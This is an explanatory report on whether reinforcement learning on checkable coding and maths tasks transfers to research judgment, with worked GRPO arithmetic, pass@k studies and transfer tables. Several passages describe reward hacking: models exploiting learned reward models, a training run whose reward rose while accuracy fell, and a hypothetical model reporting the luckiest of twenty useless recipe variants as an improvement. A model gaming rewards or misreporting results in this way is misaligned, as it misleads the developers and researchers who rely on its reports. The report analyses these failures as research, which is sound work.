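# Transfer from reinforcement learning on verifiable coding tasks to open-ended research judgment

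## What is being trained, and what would have to transfer?

A language model is a program that continues text. Since late 2024, companies have made these models much better at programming and mathematics, partly by training them on problems that a computer can mark. Research involves many decisions that no computer can mark, such as which question to pursue, which experiment would answer it and what the result means. Research judgment is the ability to make these decisions well, and it is an open question whether training on markable problems improves it.

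AI may automate the coding in AI research before it automates the rest. How fast research moves after that depends partly on whether training on coding tasks also improves research judgment, and forecasters who model automated AI research have to assume an answer.

### From base model to trained model

Engineers first train a network on a very large body of text, adjusting its parameters until it assigns high probability to each next token (a word or part of one) given the tokens before it. The resulting base model has learned a great deal but is awkward to use. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of a base model that is given the question "What is the capital of France?" and continues with the same question about Germany and then Italy.

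Post-training is everything that follows pretraining. Lambert divides it into instruction tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers; preference tuning, which moves it towards answers that people like better; and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts a task and earns a reward when an automatic check passes. The term RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly documented model that went through these stages in that order.

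RLVR was a small finishing step there, but DeepSeek-AI (2025) gave it a much larger role in *DeepSeek-R1*. They applied RLVR directly to a base model, without first training it on example answers, and called the result R1-Zero. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### One step of RLVR on a coding task

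Take a small exercise: write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The exercise comes with unit tests, which call the function on a known input and compare its output with the right one. One test might require that the median of 3, 1, 2 is 2, another that the median of 4, 1, 3, 2 is 2.5. A training step then goes like this:

1. The model writes several solutions, say eight. They differ because the model draws each token at random from its own probabilities.
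2. A program runs all eight against the unit tests.
3. A solution that passes every test gets a reward of 1 and any other gets 0. Suppose six of the eight overlook that a list of even length has two middle numbers, so that two pass.
4. The training algorithm converts the rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each solution did than the group.
5. It then adjusts the model's parameters so that the two passing solutions become more probable and the six others less.

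A widely used algorithm for the last two steps is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. If r_i is the reward of attempt i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Here the rewards are two ones and six zeros, so the mean is 2/8 = 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 for each pass and 0.0625 for each failure, 1.5 in total. Dividing by eight gives 0.1875, and the square root of that, the standard deviation, is about 0.43. Each passing solution therefore has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), a paper on training a reasoning model, writes the deviation out in this form. Dividing by seven, as statisticians often do for small samples, would give +1.62 and −0.54 and change nothing of substance.

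The advantages add up to zero, so the two successes together carry as much weight as the six failures. Rarer successes get more weight. If only one solution had passed, its advantage would have been +2.65, compared with +0.38 each if seven had passed. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing, so RLVR can only train a model on problems it already solves some of the time. For that reason, Lambert reports, many developers test the model on each problem beforehand and keep the ones it solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

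The adjustment works on probabilities. Let ρ_i be the probability of attempt i under the adjusted model, divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. GRPO changes the parameters so as to raise the group average of

min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i)

minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. A positive advantage pulls ρ_i above 1 and a negative one pushes it below. The clip keeps each step small. With ε at 0.2, a passing solution contributes nothing more once it has become 20% more probable. Many developers of reasoning models have since dropped the drift penalty, to let the model explore further. The method's core has stayed put: *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) still describes it with a group of attempts and rewards of 0 or 1. DeepSeek-AI ran it with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per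 step.

The advantage is assigned to the whole attempt, so every token in a passing solution gets the same credit, whether it was part of a sound idea, a needless detour or a lucky guess. DeepSeek-AI chose this deliberately and placed no constraint on the reasoning that leads to an answer. Training therefore strengthens any habit of thought that tends to accompany a pass, whether it might be useful outside programming or only helps with unit tests.

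### Verifiers and reward models

The unit tests in the exercise are a verifier, which is a program, or sometimes a model, that checks an attempt against a test or a reference answer. Preference tuning has usually relied instead on a reward model, which is trained on human preferences and scores a whole response without a reference answer.

Liu, Shi and Sun's survey for statisticians, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), explains how a reward model is trained. People read two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The model gives each response a score r, on the assumption that people prefer response y to response z with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). That probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when y scores one point higher. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

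Two of Lambert's examples show the difference. If the task is to add up the prime numbers below 20, a program can check whether the answer is 77. An explanation of opportunity cost can't be checked this way, so somebody has to judge whether it is clear, accurate and complete.

A reward model can therefore score far more kinds of tasks than a verifier can, but it is easier to exploit. Its scores contain errors, and Liu and colleagues point out that training for high scores will concentrate on the responses the model overrates. This is reward hacking, which means obtaining a high reward in a way the task's designer did not intend. DeepSeek-AI did not use learned reward models for its reasoning tasks because it had observed reward hacking in large training runs. When it later used them for general conversation, it did so only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps.

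Verifiers can reward incorrect solutions too. A "median" function that returned the right output for the two lists in the tests and wrong outputs for every other list would receive a reward of 1. Even a sound check usually captures only a narrow notion of quality, as Liu and colleagues note.

GRPO works with scores from any source, and in *DeepSeekMath* they came from a reward model. A developer could therefore sample eight research proposals instead of eight functions and compute their advantages in the same way. But developers lack a trustworthy way to score the proposals, though some researchers have tried having a model score them against written rubrics.

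### Which parts of a research project can a program check?

A machine-learning student might spend a month training small language models to find out whether they learn faster when the training texts are ordered from shortest to longest than when the order is random.

| Step | In the example | When can a program check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Problem choice | Spending the month on text order and not on, say, a better filter for bad data | Never in full |
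| Experiment design | Same texts, model size and computing for both orders; five runs of each; a target error rate set in advance | Mostly later, when the results are in |
| Implementation | Code that sorts the texts, feeds them to the model and records the error rate | At once |
| Interpretation | The sorted runs reach the target 8% sooner; is that the order, chance or something else? | Later, through further runs |
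| Stopping or changing course | Dropping the idea, or trying it on a larger model | Never, unless somebody also follows the other path |

RLVR is well suited to implementation, which means writing, debugging and running the code for an experiment that somebody has already specified. A unit test can confirm within seconds that the code delivers every text exactly once and in order of length.

The design is harder. Suppose the short texts are mostly dialogue and the long ones mostly encyclopaedia articles. Sorting by length then also sorts by kind of text, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. The code still passes every unit test. Someone may discover the flaw later by repeating the experiment on texts of a single kind and finding that the advantage vanishes.

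Feedback on how a researcher interprets results also comes late. If runs that differ only in their random starting point vary by 6%, an average lead of 8% over five runs is weak support for the idea. A student who believes in the effect anyway is implicitly predicting that it will hold up, and twenty more runs would test that prediction.

Problem choice and stopping decisions are hard to score because nobody sees how the alternative would have turned out. To score a decision to abandon a project, someone would have to continue it and see what happened, which is practical for a small project but rarely for a large one. Similarly, a question's worth depends on the questions that nobody pursued in its place. Substitute measures such as citations arrive months or years later and may reflect the authors' fame or the size of their computing budget.

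All the steps except implementation call for research judgment, often called research taste, which means deciding which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and what their results show. According to *TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure taste in language models, taste applies wherever "an open-ended decision arises without an obvious way to find the right answer". Building on work by David Owen of the research institute Epoch AI, *TastyBench* separates engineering from the rest of AI research and notes that benchmarks are plentiful for engineering but scarce for the rest. It divides taste into a strategic part (choosing problems, noticing which anomalies deserve a closer look) and a tactical part (designing experiments, analysing results). The strategic part corresponds roughly to problem choice, and the tactical part is experimental judgment, which applies once the problem is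 fixed. Stopping can belong to either, since a researcher may drop one way of measuring an effect or drop the question altogether.

A fixed numerical goal makes experimental judgment checkable at the end of a project, but only in combination with coding skill. If a supervisor asks the student for the lowest error rate attainable with a hundred hours of computing, the result depends on the design, the code and the interpretation. A low error rate alone is not enough to tell whether judgment or coding skill produced it.

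### What counts as transfer

Transfer occurs when training on one kind of task improves a model's performance on another kind that the training left out. To show that the training caused the improvement, a researcher has to compare the same model before and after that training, with nothing else changed.

*Tulu 3* used RLVR to train on two sets of mathematics problems and a set of instruction-following tasks that a program can check. During this stage, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on school mathematics, one of the trained tasks, rose from 84.3 to 87.6. On untrained tasks, its coding score stayed at 83.9, its mixed reasoning score went from 65.8 to 66.0, and its general knowledge score fell from 68.7 to 68.2. This is almost no transfer, but the run was tiny by later standards, so it is weak evidence about large runs.

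Outsiders can rarely make the comparison for a finished commercial model. Lambert describes recent recipes in which developers train several specialist models, each with its own reinforcement learning, and then train a single model to reproduce all their abilities. Kimi K3 combines nine specialists and DeepSeek V4 more than ten. If such a model designs good experiments, the cause could be the scientific papers in its base training, the example answers, the human preferences or the coding practice, and testing the finished model cannot separate these causes.

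It also matters how different the new tasks are from the training tasks. For a model trained on coding, the closest other fields are checkable ones such as physics, where problems still have right answers and transfer is easy to measure. Lambert writes that gains from RLVR extend to some fields the model never practised. In *DeepSeekMath*, reinforcement learning on questions from only two collections of mathematics problems improved the model on all the other mathematics benchmarks its developers tried, which is transfer within a single subject.

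Open-ended answers, such as essays or advice, are further from the training tasks. They have no reference answer, but a reader can compare two of them immediately. R1-Zero was limited in writing and open-domain question answering, which suggests that transfer to such tasks may be weak. DeepSeek-AI added example answers and reward models to produce the full R1. But R1-Zero had also skipped the instruction tuning that normally teaches a model how to answer people, which may explain some of its limits. The full R1 does show the outward habits of reasoning on such tasks. When asked for a short poem about a goldfish, it first writes several paragraphs of notes on imagery and rhyme. But R1 had also trained on writing, so this may not be transfer, and whether the notes improved the poem is a matter of taste.

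Research judgment is even further from verifiable coding tasks, because it has neither a right answer to check against nor quick feedback. Two proposals can read equally well even though one relies on a comparison that turns out to be worthless six months later. After RLVR, a model could write more persuasive proposals and still pick the wrong experiment, so higher marks from readers would not show that its judgment had improved.

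## Why might practice on checkable tasks improve judgment, and why might it not?

Training on coding tasks might improve research judgment because hard coding problems exercise habits that researchers also need, and because a base model may already have learned some research judgment from its training text. But RLVR strengthens whatever helps an attempt pass, and much of research judgment has no effect on whether a unit test passes.

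### Habits that might carry over

A model that solves a hard problem often tries an approach, checks an intermediate result, finds a contradiction and goes back. If such attempts pass more often than others, RLVR makes these habits more common. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a widespread belief that models develop self-reflection and iterative refinement through RLVR, citing *DeepSeek-R1*. A model that has learned to look for other explanations of a failing test might do the same with a surprising experimental result.

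Debugging is the part of coding most like experimental science. Suppose a shop's program reports the wrong revenue for December. The model guesses that the program drops orders placed on the 31st, and predicts that a test order dated the 30th will show up in the total but one dated the 31st won't. It then runs both. If both show up, the guess was wrong and the model has to try another. A long coding task can contain dozens of these small experiments, each of which gives a result within seconds.

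Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, tested whether training on tasks with many turns improves individual decisions. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO and compared its next step with the original model's from the same point in the same task. On a coding task, the trained model's next step was better at only 46.8% of these points. Right after the researchers inserted a wrong step, it was better at 67.3% of them, and the trained model went on to solve 38.5% of the tasks, against 22.9% for the original. So the training made the model better at recovering from mistakes, but not at choosing steps in general.

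Part of this may come from how Zhu and colleagues scored each coding step. They counted the unit tests its code passed, so a step that only gathers information may have looked worthless. But they found the same pattern in FrozenLake, a small grid game where they could calculate the value of every move exactly. The trained model did better there at 42.8% of points overall and at 65.7% of points after an error.

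Recovering from mistakes is useful in research too, but each mistake wastes more resources. A coding agent that guesses wrong loses a few seconds, whereas a student limited to three training runs needs good first guesses. When Zhu and colleagues allowed fewer turns, the trained model's lead shrank, and on some tasks it vanished or reversed.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones?

A base model's training text includes scientific papers, peer reviews and arguments about failed experiments. It also includes a lot of poor research, and the model learns to imitate both the good work and the poor. The model might therefore be capable of good judgment but rarely show it, in which case training would only have to bring it out more often. Since 2025 researchers have argued about whether RLVR only brings out existing abilities or can also add ones that the base model lacks. Much of the argument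 depends on a measure called pass@k.

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@128 is 1 − 0.98^128, or about 92%. Researchers use pass@1 to measure how reliable a model is, and pass@k at large k to estimate what it can do at all.

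Training can raise pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, while lowering pass@128, the chance that at least one of 128 attempts succeeds. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2% of its attempts. After training, it solves one of them in 90% of attempts and never solves the other. Its average pass@1 has risen from 2% to 45%, while its average pass@128 has fallen from 92% to 50%. Most users would prefer the trained model, even though it can no longer solve one of the problems.

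Yue and colleagues found this crossover in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Where they compared solved problems, the base model could also solve nearly everything the trained model solved. They concluded that current RLVR makes existing abilities more reliable but adds no fundamentally new ones.

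*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the same crossover in a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. The table shows the percentage of problems solved within k attempts on two benchmarks.

| k | MATH-500, base | MATH-500, after GRPO | AIME 2025, base | AIME 2025, after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5 | 77.5 | 7.4 | 10.8 |
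| 4 | 83.8 | 84.6 | 16.0 | 19.1 |
| 16 | 90.8 | 88.3 | 26.4 | 26.3 |
| 256 | 96.2 | 93.0 | 53.3 | 46.7 |

AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the gap in its last row amounts to two of them.

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that a model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning, and that over hundreds of attempts these lucky answers inflate the base model's score. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore proposes counting an attempt only if its reasoning is also correct, and argues that RLVR does promote correct reasoning. But luck can't be the whole explanation. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest school-mathematics problems that the models solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. The coding results also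 showed the same crossover, and programs rarely pass a full set of unit tests by accident.

Chen and colleagues accept that pass@k falls at large k but think the fall hides real gains. If one of eight training attempts at a problem succeeds, the model's chance of solving it on each attempt is roughly 1/8, and pass@256 is then 1 − (7/8)^256, or almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can't noticeably raise its pass@256, but it keeps narrowing the range of solutions the model tries. They tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, using a rule that penalises failed attempts even if all eight fail, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. This is decent evidence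 that RLVR can add something, but it comes from 7-billion-parameter models trained on a single set of mathematics problems.

A model could also gain a new ability by combining two old ones. *From F(x) and G(x) to F(g(x))* reports that reinforcement learning can teach a model to chain operations on strings of text that it had already mastered one at a time. In *Select and Improve* (2026), however, reinforcement learning helped a model solve longer chains of sub-problems only if the model had already studied some two-part chains as example answers. Without those examples it brought no improvement, even though the model knew the individual parts. In *OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematics tests, models often scored above 69% on each of two skills after training on them separately, but in almost all cases they failed problems that needed both. Designing an experiment means combining programming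 with statistics and knowledge of a field, so good programming alone may not help a model much with this.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer a way to reconcile the two camps. They trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems, so they knew exactly what the training text contained. The base model had practised problems of 2 to 10 operations, and reinforcement learning never raised its pass@128 on those. But reinforcement learning on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 on those problems and on still harder ones. They call this range the edge of competence. The result would explain why Yue and colleagues found no new abilities, since they used standard mathematics and coding problems that pretraining covers well.

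In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave the same kind of arithmetic problem a new story, about teachers in schools instead of animals in zoos. Half of the reinforcement learning problems used the new story, but the model learned to handle it well only if simple examples of it had made up at least 1% of pretraining, and 0.1% was too little.

If large models behave in the same way, RLVR can draw out research judgment only where the training text contains enough of it. That text probably covers successes better than failures. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, an engineer's account of failed training runs, Verma (2026) complains that the field publishes only the few runs that worked. A model can learn from that record what a successful project looks like, but it will learn much less about when to give up.

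Practice with tools may extend a model's abilities further than practice at giving single answers. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions required two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. Of 100 such questions, the base model answered 77 at least once in 64 attempts, and the trained model answered 81. The trained model answered five that the base model missed and missed one that the base model answered, a split that chance alone would make at least this uneven about one time in five. The trained model made better use of what it found, but it hardly improved at deciding what to search for. If research worked the same way, RLVR would improve how a model interprets results more than how it chooses what to investigate.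 The model's score on mathematics, which it had not practised, stayed at 84 out of 100.

### What the reward leaves out

GRPO strengthens a habit only if the habit raises the share of attempts that pass. Suppose half of a model's attempts include a written prediction before each test. If those attempts pass 60% of the time and the others pass 40% of the time, the attempts with predictions get an average advantage of +0.2 and the others get −0.2, so the habit spreads. If both groups pass 50% of the time, both averages are zero and training doesn't reinforce the habit. Many good research habits don't affect the pass rate. For example, once a fix works, an attempt is no more likely to pass if the model rules out a second explanation for the bug or follows up an odd result that has no bearing on the tests.

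The model gets no practice at choosing problems, because the developer supplies them. It gets no extra reward for pointing out that the median function isn't worth writing. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, describes the same gap as a user of coding agents. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* quotes him as saying he feels he is becoming a bottleneck, because he still has to know "what are we trying to build, why is it worth doing".

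Training may also narrow the range of ideas a model tries. In one of the runs by Chen and colleagues, the last fifteen of twenty epochs raised average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% but cut pass@256, the share of problems solved by at least one of 256 attempts, from 75.2% to 70.6%. A similar narrowing could be a serious loss in research, where one unusual idea can be worth more than a hundred ordinary ones. But an answer key picks out the right attempt in mathematics, whereas somebody would have to read all 256 research proposals and recognise the good one. Where that is impractical, a model whose typical proposal is better may be more useful, even if its proposals are more alike.

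Finally, the model may learn to hack the reward. Verma describes a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Zhang and colleagues reduced the problem by also rewarding correct intermediate steps. They knew the correct steps because they had generated the problems themselves, but nobody knows the correct steps for an open research question.

### Twenty recipes that make no difference

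Research feedback is noisy as well as slow, so a badly chosen check can reward wrong conclusions. Suppose a model is asked to improve a training recipe (the settings engineers use to train a network), and it tries twenty variants, none of which has any real effect. Test scores still vary by chance between runs of the same recipe, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of the twenty will be, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best variant will look about 0.93 points better than the original recipe.

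If the developer rewards the highest recorded score, the model earns its reward by submitting the lucky variant and reporting it as an improvement. Trying more variants raises the reward, because the best of five worthless variants looks 0.58 points better on average, and the best of a hundred looks 1.25 points better. Over many training steps, the model could raise its reward considerably just by learning to run many recipes and report the best one, without learning anything about the recipes themselves.

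Now suppose the developer uses the submitted variant to train a new network from a new random starting point, then scores that network on new questions. The expected improvement is zero, so luck in the original runs no longer helps. New questions without a new training run might not be enough, because the first network may be better than average by chance. It would then do well on other questions too, even though the variant didn't improve it.

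A single rerun is still noisy. If the developer rewards any improvement of at least 0.5 points, a worthless variant picked as the best of twenty earns the reward about 97% of the time on its recorded score, 16% of the time on one rerun, and about 2% of the time on the average of four reruns. Small test sets cause similar problems. Verma mentions an evaluation whose ranking changed when he expanded it from 36 samples to 500.

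Even with four reruns, the verifier doesn't reward the right conclusion, which is that none of the variants helps. The developer would have to let the model report "no effect" and reward that report when the reruns support it. RLVR on the same coding task could therefore train a model to interpret noisy results carefully or to exploit the noise, depending on what the verifier checks.

A better check would need about fifty runs of each recipe to detect a real improvement of 0.2 points against this noise, at two standard errors. A unit test takes seconds, so a developer could probably use the same resources to give the model a great deal of coding practice.

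### Does progress follow verifiability?

Some researchers think that differences in how easily and clearly work can be checked largely determine where AI advances. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, AI researcher Jason Wei proposes as a law that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked from better to worse.

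Coding exercises with thorough tests have the first four properties. The recipe problem has an objective answer and a ranking, but checking it is slow and noisy. Problem choice has almost none of the properties, since experts often disagree about which questions are good. Wei points out that many scientific hypotheses take far longer to check than to propose. For example, anyone can suggest a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. He expects a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much stronger on verifiable tasks.

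In a post that MarketNews reproduced, Karpathy similarly writes that skill at an unverifiable task has to come from imitation or from "neural net magic of generalization fingers crossed". He names creative and strategic tasks among those that lag. He doesn't rule out transfer, but he clearly wouldn't rely on it.

Both men mainly describe what developers can train directly. That explains well why coding improved so fast, but it doesn't show how much of the coding skill transfers to other tasks. Wei's law would still be roughly right if every hour of coding practice also improved research judgment a little.

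Tasks can also be made easier to check. Wei notes that once somebody has written an answer key or a good set of tests, a program can check any number of solutions. *rethinking verifiability*, a post on Yegon Kim's blog, adds that an agent can create checks for parts of a problem while working on it. A researcher does this when she adds a control condition to an experiment. If coding practice teaches models to build checks as well as pass them, it could plausibly improve their experimental judgment. It would help less with choosing problems, because the agent would still have to decide which checks matter.

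Some research may not need transfer. Wei's example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions to a problem, scores them automatically and builds on the best. One such problem is to find the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons. AlphaEvolve only has to solve the problem it is given, so its skill doesn't need to carry over to other problems. But a person still has to pick the problem and define the score.

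In a 2026 talk summarised by MarketNews, Karpathy qualified his earlier account, saying that uneven ability also depends on how much attention a skill gets in training, not only on verifiability. Weak research judgment in a current model could therefore mean that coding practice doesn't carry over, or just that developers have spent far less effort on research tasks than on code.

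## What do controlled training experiments show?

Researchers can measure transfer by training copies of the same model on different tasks and then giving every copy the same tests. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 did this with mathematics, code and other checkable problems. Their tests range from other kinds of checkable problem to open-ended conversation. None tests research judgment, but they show how transfer changes as the test tasks become less like the training tasks.

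### Between mathematics and code

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. They trained each copy on 40,000 problems of one kind (mathematics, code, or what they call knowledge-intensive questions from other subjects). They then tested every copy on 16 benchmarks: four in mathematics, seven in code, and five covering medicine, law, finance and facts in tables.

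Hu and colleagues also compared 18 publicly available models with the models their developers had started from. Two of these, DeepScaleR and DeepCoder, started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. Their developers used reinforcement learning to train DeepScaleR on mathematics alone and DeepCoder on code alone. The table gives the average change per benchmark, in percentage points, calculated from the published scores. Hu and colleagues' own averages differ slightly because they give more weight to benchmarks with more problems.

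| Training run | Mathematics | Code | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, mathematics | +2.9 | +1.8 | −1.4 |
| Hu and colleagues, code | −1.1 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| Hu and colleagues, knowledge | +1.7 | −0.8 | −2.8 |
| DeepScaleR (mathematics) | +4.8 | +2.8 | +1.4 |
| DeepCoder (code) | +7.2 | +3.9 | +2.7 |

In both cases, training on mathematics improved coding more than half as much as it improved mathematics. The evidence for transfer from code to mathematics is mixed. The copy that Hu and colleagues trained on code got slightly worse at mathematics, and they conclude that transfer from mathematics to code is stronger and more consistent than the reverse.

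But their code training did little to improve coding overall. The copy's score on BigCodeBench rose from 11.2% to 25.3%, but its score on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, fell from 65.2% to 53.0%, and it no longer solved any problem from the USA Computing Olympiad. With so little gain in coding skill, there was little to transfer. DeepCoder did become better at coding, and it improved even more at mathematics. On the 2024 AIME problems, for example, its score rose from 27.9% to 37.5%. DeepCoder is only one model, but it is better evidence about the effects of successful coding practice than the other run.

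Across all the public models, Hu and colleagues report even larger transfer. Models trained only on code gained an average of 9.5 points on code and 15.4 on mathematics. These averages deserve little trust, because two of the five models started from base models with very low scores. One of them, a 7-billion-parameter model built for programming, passed 0.5% of the simple exercises in MBPP before reinforcement learning and 76.8% afterwards. Its score on school word problems rose from 11.4% to 80.1%. Since it was built for programming, it almost certainly scored so low at first because it wrote its answers in a form that the marking program couldn't use.

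### Other questions with right answers

In both comparisons in *Breaking Barriers*, Hu and colleagues found that gains in mathematics and code did not extend to the knowledge questions. Public models trained on mathematics, code or both improved by 11.1 points on mathematics and 5.8 on code, but lost 0.3 points on knowledge. They conclude that gains carry over inconsistently and can vanish when a task requires a different pattern of reasoning.

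To measure how much the patterns differ, they had one model solve 1,470 of the test problems and another label each step of its reasoning as planning, setting up the problem, carrying out a step, checking and so on. They then used the Jeffreys divergence to compare how often each kind of step occurred in each field. If p and q are the shares of one kind of step in two fields, the divergence is the sum of (p − q) ln(p/q) over all kinds of step, which is zero when the two fields have the same mix. It was 0.18 between mathematics and code, 0.29 between mathematics and knowledge, and 0.69 between code and knowledge, so by this measure the reasoning used for coding differs most from the reasoning used for questions about law or medicine.

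Factors other than the mix of steps could also explain the loss. Many questions about medicine or finance depend on facts that programming practice doesn't teach, such as which drug to prescribe. Much of the loss also comes from a single benchmark, FinBench, on which all three trained copies scored 5 to 11 points lower. Without it, the average change on the knowledge questions is almost exactly zero for the copy trained on mathematics and +0.2 points for the copy trained on code. The copy trained on knowledge questions also became worse at them, so the test may be a poor match for what the model practised.

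DeepScaleR and DeepCoder both improved on the knowledge questions, but three other public models from the same starting point lost between 0.7 and 2.9 points. Those three had also gained less in mathematics than the first two, so perhaps such transfer appears only when training works well. Longer training alone did not produce it. When Hu and colleagues extended their mathematics training from 100 steps to 1,200, the gain in mathematics grew from 1.7 points to 4.7, but the loss on everything else grew from 0.3 to 1.5.

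Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, divided checkable problems more finely, into six fields. For each field, they trained a separate copy of a 7-billion-parameter base model on 3,000 problems, then tested every copy on all six fields. The table compares the effects of training on code and training on the tested field itself, in percentage points.

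| Tested field | Gain after training on code | Gain after training on that field |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +5.9 | +17.0 |
| Code | +9.3 | +9.3 |
| Science | +7.2 | +3.7 |
| Logic puzzles | +1.0 | +25.4 |
| Simulation of programs | +1.5 | +8.0 |
| Questions about tables | +3.7 | +23.2 |

Training on code raised the science score more than training on science did. The science test consists of graduate-level questions, and the model can't have learned much chemistry from the code problems. Cheng and colleagues think the base model had already learned a lot of mathematics, code and science from its pretraining text, and that reinforcement learning on almost anything helps it use what it learned. Training on questions about tables, for instance, raised the mathematics score by 11.5 points, about twice as much as training on code did. Logic puzzles, simulation and tables are rarer in pretraining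 text, and the model improved substantially on each of them only when it was trained on that task.

In the simulation task, the model reads a short program and must work out, without running it, what it will output or which input would produce a given output. The task is close to programming, and it also resembles the part of experimental judgment that involves predicting a result before running the experiment. Yet training the model to write programs that pass tests raised its score only from 8.0% to 9.5%, a difference of about three questions on a test of at most 200.

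Training in one field also improved scores in other fields more on easy tests than on hard ones. On HumanEval, training on logic puzzles raised the score by 10.3 points, almost as much as the 11.5 points from training on code. On LiveCodeBench, which has harder programming problems, training on code raised the score by 7.8 points, and no other single field raised it by more than 3.5. When Cheng and colleagues replaced a mixed set of mathematics problems with mostly hard ones, the AIME score rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but the HumanEval score fell from 82.3% to 73.1%. If transfer to research judgment is like transfer to the harder tests, training in other fields won't improve it much.

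The same pattern appeared in a 32-billion-parameter model, so it isn't limited to very small models. A copy trained on all six fields did about as well in each field as the copy trained only on that field. The mixed-field copy trained on 18,000 problems, but that was 3,000 per field, the same number each single-field copy received. Developers who want broad ability can therefore train on many fields at once rather than rely on transfer, as long as each field has a verifier.

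### Learning from its own attempts or from another model's

Transfer also depends on how a model learns. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared more than 20 public models that do well in mathematics. Many had not improved at other tasks, and some had become worse. Models trained with reinforcement learning generally transferred better than models trained with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce example solutions. This held across model sizes and families. Because the public models also differed in their training data, Huan and colleagues ran a controlled comparison.

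They measured transfer with a ratio. On each benchmark, a model's relative gain is its new score minus its old score, divided by its old score. The transferability index for a group of tasks is

TI = 100 × (average relative gain on those tasks) / (average relative gain on mathematics)

If training raises a model's mathematics scores by 50% on average and its coding scores by 10%, the index for coding is 20. An index of zero means no transfer, and a negative index means the model has become worse at the other tasks.

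The controlled comparison used copies of a 14-billion-parameter base model, all trained on the same set of math problems. One copy was trained with GRPO, with a reward for each correct final answer. Another was trained to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model that reasons at length before answering. The table shows their percentage scores.

| Benchmark | Base | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
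|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical exam questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
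| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Spotting false claims (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Imitation and reinforcement learning both taught the model mathematics. On the eight other tests, the model did worse on six after imitation but improved on all eight after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also raised its programming score by 10.9 points without programming practice. On the last four tests, which need little reasoning, the index is +29 for reinforcement learning and −41 for imitation.

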